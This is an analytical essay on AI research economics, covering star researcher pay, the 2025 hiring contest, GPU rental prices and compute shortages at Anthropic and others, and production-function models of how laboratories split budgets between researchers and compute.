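Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay for AI researchers: about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, around $1 million for a typical researcher at a frontier laboratory, and over $30 million for a few stars.

The accounts that OpenAI's British subsidiary has to file are unusually detailed. It employed 110 people on average in 2025, and they cost £258 million, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Salaries averaged £794,000, and share awards added about £1.5 million each. The average is a poor guide to what any one researcher earns, because the London office also employs sales, marketing and government-affairs staff, as Xataka points out, and the company put its R&D costs at only £117.8 million.

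The same accounts show roughly how the increase was split between people and pay. In 2024 the average headcount was 55 and staff costs were £60.7 million, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). Staff costs then rose a little more than fourfold, as headcount doubled and the cost per person slightly more than doubled. If nothing else had changed, this would fit an η of about 0.9. But other things probably changed, including the mix of jobs and the value of OpenAI's shares. The office could also recruit from other London employers, so η for the whole field may well be lower.

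OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or roughly $6 billion across its staff of about 4,000. That average was about seven times what Google paid before going public and 34 times what other companies paid before doing so. These comparisons use figures from the research firm Equilar, reported by the Wall Street Journal and cited in Ben's Bites' *OpenAI financial data*.

Anthropic's expense for stock-based compensation, which is pay in shares or rights to shares, rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, NDTV Profit reports. The 2026 figure excludes restricted stock units, a type of share award that Anthropic could not record as an expense until it listed its shares. If it had listed on 30 June, it would have recorded another $2.9 billion for them.

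Anthropic has hired quickly as well as raised pay. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If headcount grew at a steady percentage rate, it rose about 2.7-fold in the last twelve months of that period. Quarterly personnel costs rose 3.5-fold over a year, from $489 million to $1.71 billion, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. By this estimate, the cost per person rose only about 30%, and most of the extra money paid for additional people. The cost figures leave out stock units, so the true rise in pay was larger.

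A shortage of money hardly limited Anthropic's hiring. At the end of June, the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the company filing reviewed in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would cover personnel costs for about 19 years at the latest quarterly rate, though the same money must also cover computing, which costs much more.

About two-thirds of staff costs at Anthropic and at OpenAI's British arm were paid in shares. A company can issue shares without spending cash, so a shortage of cash limits pay less directly than it limits chip purchases. Other shareholders bear the cost, and the value to staff depends on the share price. Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each when it listed in November 2026. At that price, its employees' options and stock units covered shares worth $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee, according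 to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. The options let staff buy shares at an average of $2.91, so most of their gain came from the company's growing value, and Anthropic did not have to find $44 million per person in its research budget.

### The hiring contest of 2025

In June 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new laboratory devoted to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon complained on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted (*Meta Is Offering OpenAI Employees $100 Million Bonuses to Switch Companies*).

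Meta disputed this, and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, accused Altman of dishonesty, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, said that reports of $100 million signing bonuses for the three of them were "fake news". But Bosworth told Meta's employees that some recruits had been offered $100 million in total compensation, not as a signing bonus. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report that $100 million was the first year's pay in some larger deals.

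Other reported offers were larger. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* put the typical offer for the new team at $200 million over four years. Ruoming Pang, who led the team behind Apple's AI models, moved to Meta, reportedly for more than $200 million over several years. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported $250 million over four years for a start-up founder.

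The highest figure is also the most doubtful. According to Startup Daily's *YEAH BUT NAH*, Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, $1 billion, which might have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch turned it down. A Meta spokesperson called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) reported that Meta conceded it had approached a handful of people at the start-up and made one "sizeable offer" there. Nobody had accepted at that point.

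Altman had reason to overstate the offers, since large ones made the staff who stayed look loyal, and Meta had reason to understate them, since every large figure in the press raised the price of its next recruit. The value of such packages also depends on share prices and on staying for years. Still, the denials concern the form of the offers and the very largest amounts, and Bosworth confirmed $100 million for some people.

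### New researchers or the same ones

Most of the people in these stories were already working on AI. After Pang left Apple, at least three colleagues followed him to Meta, and others went to OpenAI, Cohere and xAI. About a dozen important AI staff had left Apple that year, and Pang's core team had only 50 to 60 members, according to Segye Ilbo's *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전*. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes how Meta's rivals then hired people from Meta and from each other. Such moves raise total wages without increasing the number of AI researchers.

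Counter-offers add even less, because a researcher who accepts one stays in the same job at higher pay. Bosworth said OpenAI was matching Meta's offers, and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff the company was revising its pay.

The bidding may have gone so high because so few people have the necessary skills. Aaron Sines of the recruitment firm Razoroo told Segye Ilbo that perhaps 1,000 people in the world, and at most 2,000, can both develop a large general-purpose model and put it into use. They know which data to discard and which experiments failed, which published papers and code mostly leave out. If the pool is that small, η is close to zero within any one year, and doubling the money spent on researchers mainly doubles their pay.

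The figure of 2,000 is a guess by someone whose business benefits from scarcity, and it covers only the most experienced group. Anthropic alone added more than 4,300 employees in 21 months. Many of them do not do research, but the company clearly hired from beyond a pool of 2,000 people whom all its rivals were also trying to hire. The pool can also grow, because people enter it by helping to train large models. Enlarging it requires computing time on large machines as well as university places.

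Claims of a wider shortage need more caution. The consultancy Bain expects the United States to need over 1.3 million AI workers in 2027 and to have fewer than 645,000. It also reports that since 2019 AI job advertisements have grown by 21% a year and pay for people with AI skills by 11%. Such a gap depends on the level of pay, because as pay rises some employers give up hiring and some workers retrain. American officials and business leaders predicted shortages of scientists in the 1980s, and the head of the National Science Foundation eventually apologised for the agency's part in those predictions.

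Counts of researchers would be better evidence than forecasts, but company headcounts include other staff. One large study linked publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. According to Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026), the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. As the gap widened, researchers concentrated in large established firms, and industry increasingly attracted young and foreign-born people. Researchers who move to large firms are changing employers, which doesn't increase the number of researchers. Foreign-born researchers add to the US total, but not to the world total if they were already working on AI elsewhere.

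A move can still speed up research. A researcher who was waiting for chips may get more done at a company that has them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how people who leave a well-equipped laboratory can take its methods to a poorer one, which then doesn't have to pay to rediscover them. But the team left behind loses time. After Pang left, Apple had to appoint a new head and change who reported to whom.

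Recruits from outside AI clearly enlarge the field. In Israel, companies pay sought-after AI researchers and engineers between 50,000 and 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). The people they hire include outstanding new graduates and others who showed promise in military service, some with little work experience. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, recruited academics and mathematicians in Israel as well as engineers from Google. A mathematician can start on AI without another doctorate, so the number of AI researchers can grow faster than the number of scientists in general, although mathematics loses the people who move.

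A laboratory can also get more people for its budget by hiring where pay is low, at least until its rivals do the same. Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, says that one software engineer in Silicon Valley costs as much as three or four of the same standard in Europe.

Supporters of very high pay can reply that it draws people in over time. Romer's students did not know what scientists earned, whereas anyone who reads a newspaper in 2026 knows that AI pays well. Sanders and Schneier worry that technical experts on modest salaries elsewhere may reconsider their careers. They count this as a loss to science, but it would increase the number of AI researchers. High pay does attract people, but slowly. By Romer's figures, a school-leaver attracted by the offers of 2025 would take eight to twelve years to finish a doctorate. People who switch subjects or start after a first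 degree arrive sooner, but they still need experience before they can replace the people Meta was bidding for.

High pay may also begin to reduce the number of researchers, because someone with $44 million in shares has less need to work. Andrew Benson, whose firm tracks employee shareholdings, is quoted in Tiền Phong's *Mỹ* as saying that few people have left Anthropic so far. He attributes this to the value of what they would give up. That reason weakens once staff can sell their shares freely.

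### Why one researcher can be worth so much

If these offers mostly move researchers between laboratories, a laboratory needs another reason to make them. In an interview that Siegler quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a company planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to get the 50 or 70 best researchers. At $50 million a year each, 60 of them would cost $3 billion a year.

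The calculation depends on how much computing a good idea saves. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. A method that did the same work with 1% less computing would save the company $400 million a year. A researcher paid $50 million would need to cut computing by only 0.125% to save that much in a year.

But the right comparison is with the next-best candidate. If somebody else would have found the same method two months later, hiring the star gains two months of savings, or about $67 million. If the delay were only two weeks, the gain is about $15 million and the offer was too high. Nobody outside the laboratories can observe these delays, and the laboratories may be guessing too.

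The gain to the field is even smaller. If a researcher makes a discovery at Meta that they would otherwise have made at OpenAI, the move changes which company profits first. It speeds up the field only if the new employer lets the researcher test more ideas or uses the result on a larger scale.

High pay is also weak evidence of very high ability. Epoch AI explains the stars' pay with the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. This happens when one person's work reaches a huge market and several less able workers cannot replace it. AI meets the first condition because the same few models serve nearly a billion users, and the second because laboratories can run only so many experiments. Suppose a laboratory has room for ten large experiments, and the star learns something from three of them while a very good researcher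 learns something from two. The star is only 50% more productive but might earn ten times as much, because hiring more very good researchers may only produce the same two results again.

Epoch AI gives two other reasons for very large pay offers: top researchers know the results of costly experiments that rivals have not run, and companies that believe they are in a race will pay for even a slight lead. A laboratory that makes such an offer is therefore partly buying knowledge that another laboratory already has.

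The superstar argument depends on experiments being scarce, so it would be weaker if computing became plentiful. Researchers also care about this scarcity, so a laboratory can recruit by spending on equipment as well as pay. Zuckerberg told The Information that Meta could attract people by offering more computing power per researcher, and Globes reports that candidates in Israel also choose employers by the computers available.

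## Equipment: whether more money brings more computing power

Laboratories that use computing power to attract researchers first have to get it. They need chips, memory, and a building with enough electricity to run them, and they usually have to wait for all three. Then they have to divide the machines between research and paying customers. Money helps at every step, but it shortens some waits much more than others.

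### Renting or buying

Laboratories that rent their chips get them from the big cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) or from younger specialists called neoclouds, such as Nebius and CoreWeave. They can pay by the hour with no commitment or sign a contract for months or years. The largest laboratories tend to sign for four or five years and take a whole cluster of 50 to 100 megawatts at once. A cluster of that size holds roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

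Buying chips suits a company that keeps them busy all the time. But the owner must pay up front and then cover electricity, maintenance and upgrades, as The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* explains. Nebius estimates that revenue from its recent contracts of one to three years pays back the investment in 19 months, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026). A customer who rents for three years therefore pays nearly twice what the equipment cost, although part of that covers Nebius's running costs. Anthropic has begun to get chips directly from suppliers such as Broadcom and install them in rented data centres, which Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) attributes to the high price of scarce computing power.

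Chips cost far more than the buildings that house them. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that, for Anthropic's American expansion, lenders committed $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt of TPUs (Google's AI chips) and $15.2 billion for data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts. Per gigawatt, that is up to $34.5 billion for chips and $10.6 billion for buildings. The buildings cost more than this because the developers also put in their own money.

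### What an experiment costs

GPU rents rose for most of 2026. By August, Nvidia's H100 rented for nearly $3 an hour, and the newer B200 for $5.50 to $5.80, according to Digital Citizen. Customers who pay as they go are charged more. The table compares those market rates with Nebius's prices, which come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

| Chip | Market rate per hour, August | Nebius, before 1 October | Nebius, from 1 October |
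|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nearly $3 | $3.85 | $4.50 |
| H200 | – | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| B200 | $5.50–5.80 | $7.15 | $8.50 |
| B300 | – | $7.85 | $9.50 |

IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reports that renting an H100 in July cost between $1.38 and $12.29 an hour, depending on the provider, and that Google Cloud's list price was about $11.06. Estimates of how fast prices have risen also differ. Figures quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* show that B200 rental prices had more than doubled since January, while Digital Citizen's figures show a rise of less than a fifth.

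A small experiment might use eight H100s for three days, or 576 chip-hours. That would cost about $1,700 at the market rate, $2,600 at Nebius's new price and $6,400 at Google's list price. A large experiment might use 10,000 B200s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about $41 million at $5.65 an hour.

Hardly anyone can rent the chips for just the one large experiment. SemiAnalysis reports that most large neoclouds want customers to sign for at least a year and prefer two or three. A year of 10,000 B200s at the same rate costs about $495 million. That works for a company with enough experiments to fill the year, but not for a group with $41 million and one good idea.

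The chips also have to work well together. In training, thousands of chips exchange results after each step, so the slowest one holds up the rest. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built a cluster called Colossus 1 from several generations of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reported that it was inefficient for training but that Anthropic could use it to answer customers' requests. In December 2026 Musk said that large blocks of chips with fast networks were getting more expensive, while blocks of fewer than about 5,000 were getting cheaper (as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*). SpaceX rents out large blocks, so Musk has a financial interest in their price, but the distinction makes technical sense.

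### A company with cash and too few chips

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 shows that the company has plenty of money but still cannot get the computing power it wants. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down this cost as follows.

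| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last two rows are estimates, because Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and does not publish the split. The bottom row also includes the staff's own use of Claude, the company's AI model. If final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of that row's total, roughly as Denain and Wu estimated for three other companies, then experiments and other internal work cost between $4.4 billion and $5.3 billion in six months.

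Anthropic held about $132 billion in reserves at the end of June, nearly as much as the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to the passage of the filing that thezvi quotes. Only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more, according to Understanding AI (2026). Anthropic's reserves would have paid for more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending.

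Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with customers wanting more than it could supply. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, said in September that finding enough computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

This is mostly due to the delay between ordering and delivery. Anthropic usually books its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), so most of what it used in the first half of 2026 would have been ordered between mid-2024 and mid-2025. In the first half of 2025, the company took in $1.16 billion, half of what it was spending on compute. Revenue then grew much faster than the capacity on order. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025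 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic linked this rise to having bought its capacity so far in advance.

A bigger order in 2025 would have been very risky. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would go bankrupt if he misjudged the timing of growth by one year (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026)). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that a company loses sales if its chips arrive late, but the chips sit idle if it has no customers for them.

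So the shortage of 2026 arose partly because Anthropic lacked money in 2025, or at least money it was willing to risk. The cash it has raised since then cannot change the orders it placed that year. A company's current bank balance is therefore weak evidence about whether funding has limited its research. It would have to be compared with the orders the company could afford a year or more earlier.

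### Paying more to get chips sooner

Anthropic did turn some of its cash into computing power quickly. Its compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter (UA.News, *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, 2026) to $9.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which was "significantly more expensive" than capacity under long contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

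Anthropic did not publish the price difference between short-term computing and its older contracts. Suppose short-term computing cost twice as much per chip-hour, the whole $5 billion fell in the third quarter, and the company had bought none in the second. The $5 billion would have bought as much computing as $2.5 billion under the older contracts. The bill rose 77%, but the amount of computing would have risen only about 32%. With a 50% premium, it would have risen about 47%. Money did bring more computing within three months, but a good part of the increase in spending went to higher prices, much as extra spending on researchers goes partly to higher pay.

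Anthropic's gain was also not all a gain for AI research, because some of the new capacity that solved its shortage came from SpaceX, another laboratory that was soon short of chips itself. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. In December Musk was looking for GB300 chips to rent, and he would accept only chips that were already running. He wanted to use them to answer users of Grok, SpaceX's own model, so that SpaceX could devote the unrented part of its newer cluster entirely to training.

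A company that keeps chips for its own use also gives up sales. Microsoft could have met its sales target for cloud computing but gave some of the capacity to its own products, according to Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. Anthropic's accounts show that in the first half of 2026 it earned $16.29 billion from $2.38 billion of computing for paying customers, or $6.84 for every dollar. At that rate, if customers were waiting for the same chips, the $41 million experiment would also mean giving up about $280 million in sales.

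That is an upper estimate because it uses average revenue, and the customers Anthropic turned away might have paid less than those it served. Cloud companies also take a fee on many of Anthropic's sales. Still, the shortage affected customers at least as much as researchers. In the same year that Anthropic limited free use and raised some prices, it increased the share of its compute going to training, research and internal use from about half to about two-thirds.

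### Memory, chips and electricity

Memory was the shortage that worsened most in early 2026. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some data-centre operators then delayed or abandoned installations because they no longer expected a good return, so the higher costs reduced the supply of computing just as demand was rising.

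The price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, shows the effect on a small buyer. It rose from about $8,565 at launch in March 2025 to $16,000 on Nvidia's marketplace in 2026, The New Indian Express reports. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to remain scarce through 2027. Manufacturers are moving production to the specialised memory that AI systems use, which helps the laboratories but leaves less memory for other buyers.

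The processors themselves depend on a few advanced factories. SemiAnalysis also found that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was short of capacity for its 3-nanometre production process. A new factory takes years to build and equip, so a budget increase in 2026 can't add much to output in 2027.

Buyers have to plan months or years ahead for delivery. SemiAnalysis reports that by April 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. In the same month Anthropic signed for about 3.5 gigawatts of new TPU capacity that would start to arrive in 2027, according to Converge Digest. Its agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts brought some chips within a few months, but the rest is spread over later years and includes chips that Amazon had not yet released (Anthropic). The lenders behind Anthropic's $34.5 billion of TPUs expect to release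 their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the machines arrive.

**Electricity.** A developer needs a site with a working grid connection, not just land next to a power line. Epoch AI explains that the developer also needs permits, electrical equipment and builders, which take time to assemble. Former cryptocurrency miners have an advantage because they already have land and power. Muppidi and Huang report that these miners and the neoclouds can often deliver sooner than Amazon or Microsoft, and that Anthropic looked into converting old coal plants and factories.

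Bryce, in *Anthropic’s $1.5 Trillion IPO Is Coming. Where’s The Juice?*, considers electricity Anthropic's biggest business risk. The company warned investors that permits, lawsuits and broken supply chains could delay power connections. It has promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that its data centres need, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). That may settle who pays, but engineers still have to build the lines. Regulators could shorten the wait without spending much. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users.

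Nebius fell behind schedule even though it had money. ServerNews reports that the company raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from a range of $20–25 billion to $27 billion. But some of the data-centre space it was renting was delayed until the first half of 2027, and it expected revenue at the bottom of its earlier range.

None of these shortages has stopped growth. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, about as much electricity as all the homes in Chicago use, and aims to double it in 2027. The shortages limit how fast laboratories can expand, but they can still expand much faster than they ever have before.

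### Chips that money cannot legally buy

Export controls can keep a buyer from getting chips, whatever the buyer is willing to pay. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told the business outlet 36Kr that the laboratory had no plans to raise funds because its problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips. Liang's hedge fund backed DeepSeek, so the remark is credible for that laboratory, but it is little evidence about Chinese companies with less money.

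MiniMax is one of those companies. Its research compute cost about $16 million a month in 2025, while Anthropic spent at least $200 million a month on training, research and internal use in the first half of that year. MiniMax could not have matched that spending even if the United States had lifted every restriction.

The chips can still be obtained in China despite the ban. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a September 2026 report on the Chinese market, lists a rent of up to 85,000 yuan a month for an H100 machine around Shanghai. With the usual eight chips in a machine and seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $2 per chip-hour, no more than Americans were paying. One buyer was willing to pay 134,000 yuan a month for an H200 machine, or about $3.30 per chip-hour. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a personal newsletter, cites a Bloomberg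 report that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the ban also covers, had turned up in a Shanghai data centre.

These prices apply to small quantities. The H200 buyer wanted at most ten machines, or 80 chips, while a 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000. Someone in Shanghai with enough money could therefore run the small experiment at roughly the American price. The large experiment needs thousands of matching chips in one place, and an open order for that many would be hard to hide from the authorities. The controls probably matter most for experiments that large.

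Chinese laboratories have still produced models that people want to use, despite restricted hardware. SemiAnalysis names two, GLM and Kimi K2.5, among the reasons for the surge in demand for chips in early 2026. Their success does not show how much faster the same researchers would have moved with more hardware. Power is another limit in China, where SMM doubts that the construction of power lines can keep up with the growth of computing.

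### Does price decide who gets compute?

An economist might object that "short of compute" just means "unwilling to pay the going price". Nebius auctions some of its capacity. Ko reports in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* that its chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said the price per megawatt was still rising at these auctions and that he expected to sell all the capacity due in 2027. Anyone who leaves an auction without chips was outbid. In the spring, some customers were paying $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market, where prices move with demand. On this view, a laboratory's shortage of chips is always a matter of money, and Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing proves it.

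The argument is strongest for groups that earn nothing from their experiments. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost, so businesses may keep buying computing power even if rents rise sharply. Research groups without revenue have to compete with them for the same chips. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a group with a fixed budget could rent 28% fewer hours.

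For part of 2026, having the money to rent GPUs did not guarantee getting them. Hourly H100 rentals were sold out from February, yet the general price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stayed at about $2.80, where it had been in November. Providers set a fixed price for hourly rentals and seldom change it, so a shortage reduces availability before it raises the price. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some existing tenants renewed their H100s at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, while a newcomer with the same budget could easily have found none to rent.

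SemiAnalysis helps laboratories find chips and sells data on their prices, so it benefits from talk of a shortage. But it later reported falling prices, which makes its earlier figures easier to believe. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius raised its hourly prices twice in three months. Then, in November, contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell by 10%. Waters cites another SemiAnalysis note reporting that SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips by up to 35%. Price movements in both directions suggest that the market is working more normally. For anyone who wants a few hundred chips, money probably mattered more at the end of 2026 than in March.

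Laboratories that need tens of thousands of connected chips, however, still have to order them long before they are built. Higher prices can increase the supply for these laboratories too, but only after a delay. Nebius says that customers' advance payments on qualifying contracts signed in the third quarter covered more than the full cost of the equipment for those contracts, up from 50–60% the quarter before. It plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion on new capacity in 2027.

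## Dividing a budget between researchers and computers

A laboratory has to divide its budget between researchers and computers. Each researcher it hires leaves less money for machines, so each person has less computing power to work with. In March 1998, during his exchange with Hanson, Moravec built a small model of this choice.

### Moravec's four scenarios

In the model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year. Human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, a million times more. A machine's speed is proportional to its cost, and the price of computing halves every year. A million is about 2^20, so a $100,000 workstation becomes fast enough around year 20.

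In the first scenario, 1,000 researchers have one workstation each, at a total cost of $200 million a year. In the other three, Moravec dismissed half or most of the researchers and gave their machines to those who stayed. He described this as using the money saved to buy computing power, but in his sums the dismissed researchers' salaries are never spent. With 500 researchers, for example, the computers cost $100 million, the same as before, and the $50 million that the other 500 people earned is left over.

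If the laboratory spends the full $200 million, each of *N* researchers gets a machine (2,000 − *N*)/*N* times as fast as the basic workstation. The table compares Moravec's results with the corrected ones.

| Researchers | Salaries left unspent | Speed per researcher (Moravec) | Human-level AI (Moravec) | Speed per researcher (all money spent) | Human-level AI (all money spent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
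| 1,000 | None | × 1 | Year 20 | × 1 | Year 20 |
| 500 | $50 million | × 2 | Year 19 | × 3 | Year 18.4 |
| 125 | $87.5 million | × 8 | Year 17 | × 15 | Year 16.1 |
| 10 | $99 million | × 100 | Year 14 | × 199 | Year 12.4 |

The correction makes little difference. Spending the salaries can at most double the money for machines, and when prices halve every year, twice the money buys a lead of one year. (In the last row the gap looks larger because Moravec rounded 13.4 up to 14.)

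These dates are only when the machines would be fast enough, and the researchers would also have to finish their work by then. They do 20,000 years of work in total in the first scenario and only 140 in the last, so each of the ten would have to discover more than 140 times as much per year as each researcher in the first. Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough trials, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He attributed the rapid advance of information technology to hundreds of thousands of workers who had made frequent small contributions and a few large ones.

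He also noted that supercomputers were less reliable than ordinary machines and had less software. The result would also cost $10 million a year to run in year 14, too much for most uses. By his price trend, that cost would fall to $100,000 around year 20, when the 1,000 researchers' workstations would have been fast enough anyway.

Hanson answered that the model was only a start because it did not specify how many trials were needed, what each would cost, or how their number depended on the number of researchers. He asked for a production function giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of people and MIPS, which could be used to find the best plan. He also pointed out that leaving out such a function had an odd consequence. If adding workers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day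 the hardware became cheap enough.

### A formula for research effort

Whitfill and Wu use a production function that is common in economics:

*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *F* is research effort, *K* is the compute used for research and *L* is the number of researchers. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Compute and researchers are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. When σ equals 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function *F* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). As σ approaches 0, the scarcer input alone determines research effort. For any σ, doubling both inputs doubles research effort.

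Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of researchers and compute, weighted equally, so that γ is 0.5 and *F* is 1. It then loses nine-tenths of its compute and keeps all its researchers. If σ is 2.58, ρ is about 0.61. Raising 0.1 to that power gives 0.24, and the average of 0.24 and 1 is 0.62. Raising 0.62 to the power 1/0.61 gives 0.46, so research effort falls to 46% of its former level.

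| σ | Effort after compute falls to a tenth | Effort after compute rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 32% | 3.2 times |
| Near 0 | 10% | No change |

The formula becomes unreliable far from the starting point. With σ at 2.58, it implies that a laboratory with no computers would keep 32% of its former research effort, which is hard to believe of AI research. That value of σ was estimated from laboratories with plenty of computers, so it is a poor guide to what they would do with almost none.

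Research effort is also not the same as progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate

θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

where *A* is the present quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ captures whether earlier improvements make later ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when people working side by side duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.5, halving research effort would slow progress by only 29%.

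A formula like this can be applied to Moravec's ten researchers, using the prices of his first year, equal weights and the full $200 million. The ten would produce 68% as much research effort as the 1,000 researchers if σ is 2.58, 14% if it is 1, and 1% if it is near 0. The even split in his first scenario is the best one at any value of σ. However, the formula adds up all the compute in a laboratory, and a thousand small machines don't let anyone run one large experiment. The results therefore don't refute Moravec, whose complaint about the decades at 1 MIPS concerned the power available to a single program.

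### Two estimates of σ

No laboratory has published a trial in which it varied people and compute separately. Whitfill and Wu therefore inferred σ from what companies bought as prices changed. A laboratory that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose

*K*/*L* = [γ/(1 − γ) × *w*/*r*]^σ

where *w* is the cost of a researcher and *r* the price of compute, as in the research budget. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, the laboratory will buy about six times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2.58, twice as much when it is 1, and hardly any more when it is near 0. In logarithms, the relation is a straight line whose slope is σ.

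The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Eleven are for DeepMind, while those for DeepSeek cover only 2023 and 2024.

The quality of the data varies a good deal:

- **Researchers.** Headcounts came from PitchBook, a company database, and include staff who do no research.
- **Wages.** DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018 gave total staff costs. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was 40% of total pay.
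- **Price of compute.** They used cloud rental prices, adjusted for each chip's speed, and partly guessed which chips each company was using.
- **Training compute.** They added up Epoch AI's estimates for the models each company released in a year. If it released no major model, they repeated the previous year's figure.
- **Research compute.** This is the assumed third of training compute, the same for every company and year.

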